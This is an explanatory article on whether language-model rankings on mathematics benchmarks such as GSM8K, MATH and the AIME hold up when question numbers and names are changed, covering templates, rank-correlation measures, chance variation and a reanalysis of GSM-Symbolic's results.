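# Do rankings of language models on mathematics benchmarks survive new numbers and names in the questions?

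## Question templates and how a change of rank is measured

A benchmark for language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) is a fixed list of questions with known answers. Researchers put every question to a model and publish the percentage it answers correctly as its score. A leaderboard is a table of models sorted by that score. People choosing between models often look only at the ranking, because second place out of thirty is easier to interpret than a score of 84% on a list of word problems.

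Mathematics is popular for comparing language models because a short program can check a final answer. But the benchmark questions are public and never change, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with them. Since 2022 several research groups have replaced the numbers and names in benchmark questions and tested models on the results. They have mostly reported how far the scores fall, rather than how much the order of the models changes. The order can stay the same even when every score drops.

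### The benchmarks

GSM8K is the easiest of the common mathematics benchmarks. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected about 8,500 grade-school word problems from human writers. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. A model gets credit only if its final answer matches the stored one exactly. The test set has 5,000 problems. According to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), the sources include the AMC and the AIME, two American contests that researchers also use as separate benchmarks.

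The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs both the AMC and the AIME. MAA's *AMC 10 / AMC 12 The Official Teacher's Manual* (2025) describes the AMC 10 and AMC 12 as 75-minute tests with 25 multiple-choice questions each. Top scorers go on to the AIME, which has 15 much harder questions and lasts three hours. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are two versions of the AIME a year, so one year yields 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points of a model's score.

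Newer models already score highly on many reasoning benchmarks, as *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found for three model families. When scores cluster near the top, a few questions decide which model ranks first.

*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. It can be unintentional, because developers train on large amounts of web text, where benchmark questions circulate with their solutions. Searching the training text for exact copies will miss much of it. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) lists some other routes to contamination. The training text may contain a paraphrase, or a developer may start from an existing model whose history is uncertain, or generate practice data with another model that had seen the questions. Changing the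 numbers in a question makes a memorised answer wrong, but it does much less against a memorised *method*, which also works on the new numbers.

### From a question to a template

In a sample problem from Cobbe and colleagues, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and sixteen people share them equally. The question is how many cookies each person eats, and the answer is 4 × 2 × 12 / 16 = 6. This problem is the *original*. Here is one way to turn it into a *template*, which is a question with variables in place of its numbers or names, plus rules for the allowed values and a formula for the answer.

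1. Mark the variables. The text becomes "{name} bakes {b} batches of {d} dozen cookies in a week, and {p} people share them equally. How many does each person eat?" The 12 hidden in "dozen" stays fixed.
2. Set the ranges. Let b run from 2 to 9, d from 1 to 4 and p from 4 to 30, and let the name come from a list of first names.
3. Add the conditions. Nobody wants an answer of 7.5 cookies in a grade-school problem, so p must divide 12 × b × d without remainder.
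4. Write the answer formula, which is 12 × b × d / p.
5. Draw values at random, and throw away any draw that breaks the condition.

A draw of b = 5, d = 2 and p = 16 fails, because 120 / 16 = 7.5. A draw of Omar, 5, 3 and 12 passes and gives a *variant*: Omar bakes five batches of three dozen, 12 people share them, and each eats 180 / 12 = 15. Another draw gives Ingrid, seven batches of two dozen, 21 people, and an answer of 168 / 21 = 8. The solution steps are the same in all three questions.

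It is easy to make mistakes when writing templates, so they need to be checked. The obvious check is to put the original values back and see whether the formula returns the original answer. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) automated this check for *GSM-Symbolic*, a set of templates for GSM8K questions. They also read ten random variants of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

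The ranges in step 2 can affect how hard a question is. Mirzadeh and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about a child's toys, in which the original total is 62 and the original answer is 14. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in the ICLR Blogposts article *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, point out that the printed template draws totals from 100 upwards and answers from 85 upwards, so it can't produce the original question and its sums are bigger. They measured how often two small models make addition errors, and from that estimated the chance of getting all three sums in the problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance was 82.1% with the printed ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. For Llama3-8b, it was 98.2% and 99.0%.

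So on this one template, bigger numbers alone would lower one model's score by 4.5 points and the other's by 0.8, with no memorisation involved. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that they had to widen some ranges to get enough valid draws, and that the two models they checked add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. This gives some reassurance about the average effect, but the effect could still differ between models and so change their ranking.

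### Where the method came from

Altering benchmark questions began as a check on a single model, Minerva, which Google researchers had given extra training on mathematical text. To test whether it was reciting solutions from memory, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, took twenty random MATH questions that the mid-sized Minerva model had answered correctly and modified them by hand. They sampled 64 solutions to the original and modified versions of each question and compared the share of right answers.

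In one original, Jenny doubles her free throws at every basketball practice and makes 48 at the fifth; the question asks how many she made at the first. The researchers' version has her tripling them and making 54 at the third. With new numbers, or with light rewording, they found no clear advantage for the originals. Heavier rewording did lower accuracy somewhat, but they declined to treat that as obvious evidence of memorisation because they had less control over the difficulty. (Jenny shows how slippery difficulty is even when only numbers change. The original takes four halvings to reach 3, and the new version takes two divisions by three to reach 6.)

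Two years later Srivastava and colleagues replaced the hand-editing with code. For each MATH question they wrote one function that draws the input values, one that prints the question with those values, and one that computes the answer. For example, one question asks for the probability that the two E's are not side by side when the letters of SIXTEEN are shuffled. Their code builds random words with exactly two E's, and the answer for a word of n letters is (n − 2)/n. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved the original but only one of three variants.

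They converted 2,060 of the 5,000 test questions, choosing ones that current models could already solve, and generated three full sets of variants. A model got credit for a question only if it solved the original *and* all three variants. GPT-4 solved 1,299 originals but got credit for only 541 questions by this stricter standard, a relative fall of 58%. This was the smallest fall of any model in the study, and the largest was 80%. Of GPT-4's 541 questions, 239 were ones the team could not vary, so their "variants" were identical to the originals. These results drew attention to the size of the fall, and the team did not set out to test whether the models' ranking had changed.

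### Score and rank

A model's *score drop* is its accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on the variants. If every model on a leaderboard drops by ten points, the ranking stays the same. If model X leads model Y by g points on the originals, Y overtakes X only when X's score drop is larger than Y's by more than g. The closer two models are on the originals, the smaller the difference in score drops needed to reorder them. If they are half a point apart, a difference of slightly more than half a point is enough.

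An invented table of five models shows how to put numbers on this.

| Model | Originals | Rank | Variants | Rank | Score drop | Rank change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 1 | 86% | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 88% | 2 | 74% | 4 | 14 | 2 down |
| C | 85% | 3 | 81% | 2 | 4 | 1 up |
| D | 80% | 4 | 77% | 3 | 3 | 1 up |
| E | 71% | 5 | 66% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The *largest rank change* is 2, for model B.

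A *pair flip* is a pair of models whose order reverses between the two rankings. The five models here make ten pairs, and two of those pairs flip (B with C and B with D). B also loses nine points more than E, but it started 17 points ahead, so it still ranks above E.

*Kendall's tau* turns the flips into a number between −1 (exactly reversed orders) and 1 (identical orders). It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number of flipped pairs, divided by the number of all pairs, which here gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) use tau-b, a version that corrects for ties, to compare rankings of eleven models on the AIME and similar contests. Ties are common on such tests because one run through 30 questions has only 31 possible scores.

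*Spearman's rho* works from the rank changes themselves. Square each one, add them up, and put the sum into

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models. The squares here are 0, 4, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 6, so rho = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Four measures are useful because two reorderings can score the same on some and differently on others. If A had swapped with B, and C with D, and nothing else had moved, there would again be two pair flips and tau would again be 0.6. But no model would have moved more than one place, and rho would rise to 0.8, because it squares each change in rank and so penalises one long fall more than several short ones. The largest change is more useful for checking whether a particular model's rank was misleading, while tau is better for the table as a whole.

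Both correlations can also make the ranking in a large table look more stable than it is. A table of 25 models has 300 pairs, and most of them are between models so far apart that no plausible change of numbers would reverse their order. If the top four models finish in the opposite order and the other 21 keep their places, tau is still 0.96 and rho is above 0.99. That would be a serious failure for anyone using the leaderboard to pick the best model, so interpreting a high rank correlation also requires checking where in the table the flips occurred.

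### Two ways to score several variants

When each template has several variants, a model can be scored in two ways. The *average score* is the share of all variants that the model answers correctly. The *all-variants score* is the share of templates for which it answers every variant correctly. Researchers like this stricter score because a model rarely gets every variant right by luck, but the score is easy to misread.

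If a model has a 90% chance of solving any question, original or variant, and its attempts are independent, its average score will be about 90%. With five variants per template, its chance of getting all five right is 0.9^5, or about 59%. This all-variants score is 31 points below its score on the originals, even though changing the numbers doesn't make the questions harder for the model. The score is lower because the model has five chances per template to make a mistake, and a single mistake fails the template.

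Suppose a second model also has an average score of 90%, but solves all five variants of 90% of the templates and no variants of the rest. Its all-variants score is 90%. In general, if a model has chance p of solving each variant of a given template, its average score is the average of p over the templates, and its expected all-variants score is the average of p^5. For an average score of 90%, the expected all-variants score can range from 59% to 90%, depending on whether the errors are spread evenly across templates or concentrated in a few.

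If every model's errors are spread evenly across templates, the all-variants score is the fifth power of the average score, which widens the gaps between models but keeps their order (95% and 90% become 77% and 59%). If models differ in how their errors are spread, the order can change. A model that always solves the same 80% of templates will beat a 90% model with evenly spread errors by 21 points on the all-variants score, while trailing it by ten on the average score. That is a real difference in consistency, and some users will care about it, but it isn't evidence that the leader on the original questions ranked first because of those particular questions. The average score is the like-for-like comparison for testing whether it did.

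The stricter standard of Srivastava and colleagues was an early all-variants score that also required a correct answer to the original question, so no model could score higher on it than on the originals. They found that the fall in scores was already close to its final size with one set of variants and grew only slightly with the second and third. If GPT-4's errors had been independent, a fall of 58% after three sets would have meant a fall of only about 25% after one. GPT-4 seems to have failed on largely the same questions each time, so compounding explains little of its fall. This may not hold for stronger models, whose remaining errors could be closer to random slips.

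### Two causes of a rank change

Model B's fall from second place to fourth has two possible explanations. B may have depended on the original questions more than C and D did. Contamination would have that effect, and so would weak arithmetic that the small numbers in the originals didn't expose. Or B may have been lucky on the originals or unlucky on the variants, in which case another draw of questions would have ranked it differently. On lists of thirty or a hundred questions, chance shifts a score by several points, which is enough to swap models with similar scores.

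Drawing many sets of variants averages out the luck in B's variant score, but not the luck in its original score, because the original questions are a single fixed list. If B happened to suit that list, it will fall on every new set of variants, just as a model that had memorised the questions would.

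## How much reordering chance alone produces

### Two errors in one score

Let p again be a model's chance of solving a random variant of a given template, and call the average of p over the templates the model's true score. A value of p between 0 and 1 can mean that the model fails with some numbers, or that its answer to the same question varies from run to run because language models generate text partly at random.

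Suppose a model always solves 70 of 100 templates, never solves 10, and solves the other 20 half the time. Its true score is 80%. In a set with one variant per template, only the results on those 20 templates vary by chance. The variance of a single result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for each of the 20 and zero for the rest. The variances add up to 5, so the number of right answers typically differs from 80 by √5, or about 2.2. This is the *standard error*. Averaging 50 sets of variants divides the standard error by √50, to about 0.3 points, which is the *value error*.

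The *template error* comes from having only these 100 templates. Another 100 problems of the same kind might have included 73 that the model always solves, instead of 70. The size of this error depends on how much p varies around its mean of 0.8. Seventy templates are 0.2 above the mean, 20 are 0.3 below and 10 are 0.8 below, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.11. The standard error is √(0.11/100), or 3.3 points. More variants of each template would not reduce this error, but more templates would.

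Only the value error matters for a claim about these 100 templates with new numbers, but both errors matter for a claim about grade-school word problems in general. Together they come to 4.0 points with one set of variants and 3.3 with fifty sets.

The proportions in this example are realistic. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked small models each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times, and Llama 3 was always right or always wrong on 72% of them. Both studies repeated the questions unchanged, so with new values, models would probably be sometimes right and sometimes wrong on some more templates.

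Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) describe the sampling in the same two stages, first a template and then its values. Because the per-question results were not public, they had to assume that a given model was equally likely to answer any question correctly. For a model with 80% accuracy, that assumption predicts a spread of 4.0 points between sets of variants, compared with 2.2 in the example above. They found that the spread between GSM-Symbolic's 50 sets was narrower than they had predicted, and they suspect this is because the sets share templates.

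### Two models two points apart

Take two models with true scores of 80% and 78% on these templates, each with an independent value error of 2.2 points. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2.2² + 2.2²), or 3.2 points. The weaker model comes out ahead if chance moves the difference more than two points the wrong way. Two points is 0.63 standard errors, and a normal distribution gives a 26% chance of that. So the two models swap places in about one test in four. (Scores out of 100 are whole numbers, so more exactly the weaker model wins 21% of the time and ties 10% of the time.)

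Comparing the original questions with the variants involves two tests, and luck can reverse the order of two models in either one. The table shows both chances for several true gaps between the models, with the same 2.2-point errors.

| True gap | Weaker model ahead in one test | Order differs between two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 38% | 47% |
| 2 points | 26% | 39% |
| 3 points | 17% | 28% |
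| 5 points | 6% | 11% |
| 10 points | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The right-hand column applies to a study with one set of variants. With 50 sets, luck has almost no effect on the variant scores, so the probability of a flip is close to the middle column. All of these flips happen between models that have memorised nothing and for which the new numbers are no harder.

### Crowded and spread-out leaderboards

Because the chance that two models swap places falls quickly as the gap between their scores grows, rank changes cluster where scores are close together. A model with four others just below it can drop four places on one unlucky draw, while a model ten points from its nearest neighbour will almost never move.

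The same arithmetic shows how much wide gaps between models raise a rank correlation. If ten models are spaced one point apart and tested twice with the errors above, on average about 11 of the 45 pairs change order, and Kendall's tau is about 0.50. If the models are spaced five points apart, with the same errors, only about one pair changes order and tau is about 0.96. A researcher could therefore raise the correlation by adding a few very weak models to the table.

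Chance also tends to inflate the top score in a ranking. If ten models are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, the highest scorer will be about 3.4 points above its true score on average. On fresh variants it loses that advantage and is as likely to finish last as first. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this "winner's curse" on 14 benchmarks, none of them the mathematics benchmarks discussed here. They ranked models on a random half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The leader's score was off by 2.4 points on average. We should therefore expect some decline among the top models whenever the questions change, with or without contamination.

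### Comparing models on the same questions

The swap calculation left out the template error. For two models that answer the same questions this is often nearly right, because an easier list would raise both scores and leave their order alone. The variance of a difference between two scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the covariance, Cov, is large when the two models succeed and fail on the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a *paired* comparison, which takes the covariance into account automatically. Subtract B's result from A's on every question, then divide the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of questions. In the example, treating the two scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 5.7 points. If both models find nearly the same templates easy and hard, pairing brings it close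 to 3.2.

Readers of a published leaderboard see only totals, so they can't do this calculation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one run per question, the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the score and n is the number of questions. For models scoring near 80%, this gives 4.0 points on 100 questions and 7.3 points on a 30-question contest.

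When a benchmark has several variants of each template, the standard error of a score depends on whether the score is meant to cover the same templates with new values or other questions of the same kind. With fifty variants of 100 templates, the standard error is 0.3 points for the same templates and 3.3 points for other questions. Treating the 5,000 answers as separate observations gives 0.57 points, which is too large for the first purpose and about a sixth of the correct figure for the second. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in their own data, where pooling all the runs gave intervals about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed list and about half as wide as they should be for new problems.

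The remedy is a *clustered* standard error, with each template as a cluster. Miller's formula starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for each pair of answers in the same cluster. The term is positive if the answers tend to be right or wrong together. If the answers within a cluster always agree, the whole cluster counts as one observation. When every template has the same number of variants, a shortcut is to average the scores on each template's variants and compute the standard error from the 100 averages.

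The correction can be large. On MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems, each in ten languages, Miller found a clustered standard error 1.9 times the ordinary one. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to paraphrases by resampling whole questions instead of individual wordings.

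### What repeated runs can fix

The value error comes partly from the particular numbers drawn and partly from randomness in the model's answers to a given question. Running the same questions again averages out only the randomness in the answers. Psychologists make a similar distinction between test-retest reliability (the same form given twice) and parallel-forms reliability (two versions of a form). *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) applies that distinction to language models' choices between gambles.

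Two studies seem to disagree about how much rerunning a benchmark helps. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited reruns would narrow the interval around a typical model's score by only 14%, and by 23% at most. Wang finds that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more error than the choice of questions, so averaging many runs can make much smaller differences detectable. For two models near 50% on a 164-question programming benchmark, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing the results by question lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

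The two papers disagree mostly because they measured different things. Zhou and colleagues' figures are for single scores, where differences in question difficulty are a large source of error. Wang's are for differences between two models on the same questions, where most of that error cancels. The results also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. Zhou and colleagues used a low setting of 0.3, and on one of Wang's benchmarks randomness in the answers was the main source of error at 0.8 but not at 0.2. Rankings depend on differences between models, so Wang's result is more relevant to them, and reruns are worth doing.

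A stable ranking can take many runs. Hariri and colleagues ran eleven models 80 times on each of four 30-question contests and measured how soon the ranking matched the one from all 80 runs. After ten runs, tau was already above 0.9 on average. The ranking took about 27 runs to match exactly and stay matched on a Brown University contest, and 44 on a Harvard–MIT one. On the 2025 AIME it did not settle within 80 runs, and with 20 models it did not settle on any of the four contests. In a simulation with two models at 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 runs put them in the right order 84% of the time, and 95% confidence required about 199 runs.

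Most published leaderboards rest on far fewer runs than that. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared single-run rankings of 20 models with their 80-run ranking on the same four contests. Of the 69 ranking methods it tried, the best reached a tau of 0.78 to 0.86, depending on the contest. Among 20 models, a tau of 0.8 means that about 19 of the 190 pairs are in a different order, even though the questions were unchanged. A study that swaps in new numbers, runs each model once and reports a tau of 0.8 on a contest of this size has therefore found little or nothing beyond ordinary run-to-run variation, at least if its models' scores are about as spread out as these.

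Both studies kept the same 30 questions throughout, so their figures don't include the template error. With 30 templates in the same proportions as in the example, that error would be 6.1 points for a single model's score.

### Intervals for ranks

A rank can have an error bar, just as a score can, and the *bootstrap* is one way to compute it. This method draws 100 templates at random from the 100 on the list, allowing repeats, so that some come up more than once and others not at all. It then ranks all the models on that draw and repeats the process a few thousand times. A model's rank interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of its ranks. All the models have to be scored on the same draw each time to keep the benefit of pairing.

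Zhou and colleagues used a version that also redraws the runs within each problem. In their 16-model table, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were too close to rank with confidence, and the rank intervals covered two to four places for every model but one.

The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when models are nearly tied, which is when rank intervals are most useful. Every redraw carries over any small gap that arose by chance, as if it were real. Xu and colleagues deal with this by drawing fewer tasks each time than the benchmark contains, so that the noise in each draw outweighs these gaps. They applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks and 173 entries. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, but each kept the lead in only about 30% of the draws, and their 80% intervals ran from first place to sixth.

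Another method builds the interval for a model's rank from paired tests. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, did this for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The models were clearly distinguishable when they counted each answer as an observation, but when they counted each subject as one observation, to allow for a different choice of subjects, the intervals overlapped and three models could have been fourth. In a study of variants, templates correspond to subjects, so each template would count as one observation.

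### A test for unequal drops

Even a large rank change is weak evidence if the models' original scores were close. Testing whether the *score drop* differs between models by more than chance would settle the question. For two models, this test takes four steps.

1. For each template, take model A's result on the original (1 or 0) and subtract the share of variants it solved.
2. Do the same for model B, and subtract B's figure from A's.
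3. Average these differences over all templates. The result is the difference between the two score drops.
4. Divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of templates to get the standard error. If the average is more than about twice the standard error, chance is an unlikely explanation.

This needs many templates and per-question results, which most studies don't publish. In the running example with 50 sets of variants, the standard error of the difference in drops is 3.2 points. The two drops would have to differ by 6.3 points to pass the usual 5% threshold, and the true difference would have to be about 9 points to give an 80% chance of passing it. More sets of variants would barely help, because the remaining chance variation is in the original scores. Rerunning the original questions would remove the variation due to randomness in the models' answers, but not that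 due to the particular numbers in the questions. With 1,000 templates, the required differences would fall from 6.3 and 9 points to 2.0 and 2.8.

A list of the individual questions that a model solved in their original form but failed as variants can mislead if it is based on single runs. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with its successor, Llama 3.1, and found that 329 questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse in a single run of each model. Ten runs of each model showed no reliable change on 83 of those questions.

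Testing every pair of models on a 25-model leaderboard at the 5% threshold would produce about 15 false alarms among the 300 pairs. A single regression for the whole leaderboard is better. It predicts the odds of a right answer from the language model, the template and whether the question is an original or a variant, then adds a separate effect of the change for each model. If these separate effects don't improve the fit by more than chance would, the data provide no evidence that the change affected the models differently.

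*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) uses similar regressions on GSM-Symbolic, but fits them to one language model at a time. This tests whether each model's drop is real, not whether the drops differ between models. If one model drops by 5 points and another by 4, each with a standard error of 2.4, only the 5-point drop is statistically significant, although the two drops are practically the same.

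Using odds instead of percentage points matters when the models differ widely in ability. Suppose the new numbers make every question harder and halve each model's odds of a right answer. A model at 98% then drops to 96%, and a model at 70% drops to 54%. The second model loses far more points, although the odds halved for both and their order stayed the same. Comparisons in percentage points are fairest between models with similar scores on the original questions.

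## GSM-Symbolic: grade-school questions with new names and numbers

GSM-Symbolic is the best-known attempt to retest language models on benchmark questions with new names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, released it in 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Two other teams have disputed its results.

### The experiment

The team picked 100 questions at random from the GSM8K test set, wrote a template for each and generated 50 variants from every template. They grouped the 5,000 variants into 50 sets with one variant of each template, so every set has 100 questions that require the same solution steps as the originals.

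GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models. Four were OpenAI's (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview). The other 21 were small open models (ones anyone can download) from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Meta. The largest of these had 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All 25 date from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far stronger.

Every prompt began with the same eight worked examples, which are standard for GSM8K, and then gave the test question. The models used greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next word instead of drawing one at random. A model then gives the same answer each time it sees a question, so differences between the 50 sets come from the names and numbers. (The two o1 models were exceptions, because OpenAI's interface didn't offer this setting for them.)

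### Five suspect rows

The full results table lists each model's score on the originals, its average score over the 50 sets of variants and the standard deviation between sets. In five pairs of rows, the average and standard deviation on the variants are identical to the last digit. Each pair consists of a base model, trained only to continue text, and its instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. For example, Llama3-8b and Llama3-8b-instruct both average 74.6% with a standard deviation of 2.94, although the base model solved 61 of the originals and the tuned model solved 74. Two different models would hardly ever match this exactly over 5,000 questions, and five such pairs are even less likely, so somebody probably copied scores from one row to the other.

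*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* reports a later re-run of all ten models that supports this suspicion. The base Llama3-8b scored 47.4% on the variants and the tuned version scored 69.9%. The base Gemma-7b scored 47.7%, compared with 25.6% in the original table. In all five pairs, the duplicated figure is closer to the tuned model's new score than to the base model's, so the errors are probably in the base models' rows. Without those rows, 20 models remain.

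### Score drops and the spread between sets

Of these 20 models, 18 scored lower on the variants than on the originals, and the average drop was 5.0 points. Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 dropped the most, by 11.6 and 11.5 points. GPT-4o dropped 0.1 points, while o1-mini gained 1.5 and Llama3-8b-instruct gained 0.6.

The paper's bar chart shows every model scoring lower on the variants than on the full set of 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The 100 original questions are a better comparison, because they share their templates with the variants.

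Mirzadeh and colleagues also highlighted how much each model's score varied from set to set. The best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart for Gemma2-9b and about 15 points apart for Phi-3.5-mini. Gaps of about this size are expected with 50 sets, because the highest and lowest of 50 draws from a normal distribution are typically 4.5 standard deviations apart. Gemma2-9b's standard deviation was 3.0 points, which gives an expected gap of 13.5 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's was 3.4, which gives about 15.

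The spread matters to anyone who ranks models on a single set. Five of the models averaged between 79.1% and 83.7% on the variants, each with a standard deviation of about three points. If their errors are independent, the lowest two (Gemma2-9b-it and Phi-3-mini) would swap places on about one set in three, and the highest and lowest of the five would swap on about one set in eight.

### Names, numbers and both

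The team also tested six models on variants that changed only the names (of people, places, foods or currencies) or only the numbers. The figures are percentages, and those for variants are averages over 50 sets.

| Model | Originals | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
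| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| Average | 84.5 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 79.3 |

Changing only the names did not noticeably lower scores, and five of the six models scored slightly higher. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because changing the names doesn't change the answer. Changing only the numbers lowered scores by just over two points on average, and changing both lowered them by five. For every model except Phi-3-small, changing both lowered the score by more than the two separate effects added together. The difference was largest for Phi-3-medium, whose score didn't fall when only the numbers changed but fell 6.5 points when both did.

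The rank changes don't follow the same pattern as the score drops. New names reversed the order of two of the 15 pairs of models, with Phi-3-small falling below Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma2-9b-it, but didn't lower the six-model average. New numbers reversed one pair, as did changing both names and numbers. The difference between one reversal and two is too small to mean much.

Newer models also lose more points when the numbers change than when the names change, according to *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which tested them in several languages. When names changed, Gemini 3.0 Pro lost 1.8 points on average, GPT-OSS 120B lost 4.0 and DeepSeek V3 lost 4.7. When questions had both new numbers and irrelevant context, every model except Gemini 3.0 Pro lost at least 6.5 points. Gemini also had the highest scores, so the unequal losses widened its lead.

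### How far the ranking moved

The two rankings can be compared using Mirzadeh and colleagues' results table, though they did not make the comparison themselves. The bottom eight of the 20 models kept the same places. The table below shows the other twelve, with tied models given the average of their places.

| Model | All of GSM8K | 100 originals | Rank | Variants | Rank | Rank change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
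| o1-preview | 94.9% | 96% | 1 | 92.7% | 3 | 2 down |
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 95% | 2.5 | 94.9% | 1 | 1.5 up |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.2% | 95% | 2.5 | 91.7% | 4 | 1.5 down |
| o1-mini | 95.1% | 93% | 4 | 94.5% | 2 | 2 up |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 89.7% | 92% | 5 | 88.3% | 5 | 0 |
| Phi-3-small | 88.5% | 89% | 6.5 | 83.7% | 6 | 0.5 up |
| Phi-3-medium | 87.3% | 89% | 6.5 | 82.5% | 7 | 0.5 down |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 84.9% | 88% | 8 | 82.1% | 8 | 0 |
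| Gemma2-9b-it | 85.3% | 87% | 9 | 79.1% | 10 | 1 down |
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7% | 85% | 10 | 80.7% | 9 | 1 up |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.1% | 80% | 11 | 74.0% | 12 | 1 down |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 76.0% | 74% | 12 | 74.6% | 11 | 1 up |

Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.99 and Kendall's tau is 0.94. No model moves more than two places. Five of the 190 pairs of models swap order, and two pairs that were tied on the original questions are no longer tied.

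Chance alone could easily have done this much. Suppose that the variant averages give the models' true order, and that each score on the originals has the same chance error as a score on one set of variants. Luck on the originals would then reverse about nine pairs on average. (This assumes that the models' errors are independent. If they tend to fail on the same variants, the expected number is lower.)

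With all 25 rows included, rho is still 0.98. Gemma-7b has the largest rank change in the published table, falling 5.5 places from 17th to a tie for 22nd. This drop is probably due to a copying error, because Gemma-7b's variant score is one of the five suspect figures and the model scored almost the same on both sets in the re-run, with 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants.

Three of the five flips are among OpenAI's four models, which lead both rankings. On the 100 originals, o1-preview came first and o1-mini fourth. On the variants, GPT-4o came first, o1-mini second and o1-preview third.

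The four models were only three points apart on the original questions, though, which is a difference of three questions. The largest difference between their score drops is 4.8 points, or about two standard errors, between o1-preview and o1-mini. That would be borderline evidence of a real difference if it were the only comparison, but it is weaker evidence because it is the largest of six.

Their scores on all 1,319 test questions also suggest that the ranking on the 100 originals was the unusual one. The top seven places are the same on the full test as on the variants, starting with GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview and GPT-4o-mini. The match at the top is partly luck, since the first three models are within 0.3 points of each other on the full test. But there is no sign here that o1-preview's results on new names and numbers showed it to be weaker than its GSM8K score implied.

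The four models' scores were much further apart on harder questions, and o1-preview led. The team wrote a version of the templates with two extra conditions in each question, such as a further price cut and a discount on a phone bill, so the questions needed more steps. On this version, o1-preview scored 94.0%, o1-mini 89.1%, GPT-4o 88.0% and GPT-4o-mini 72.4%.

### The argument over significance

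The published dispute about GSM-Symbolic is over whether each model's score drop is larger than chance would produce. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which checks whether the score on the original questions is too far from the average of the 50 scores on the variants, given how precisely those scores determine the average. For Gemma2-9b-it, the average is 79.1% and the standard deviation is 3.0 points, so the standard error of the average is 3.0/√50, or 0.42 points. The score on the originals is 87%, which is 19 standard errors away. By this test, the scores of all the models they examined except Llama3-8b and GPT-4o changed significantly.

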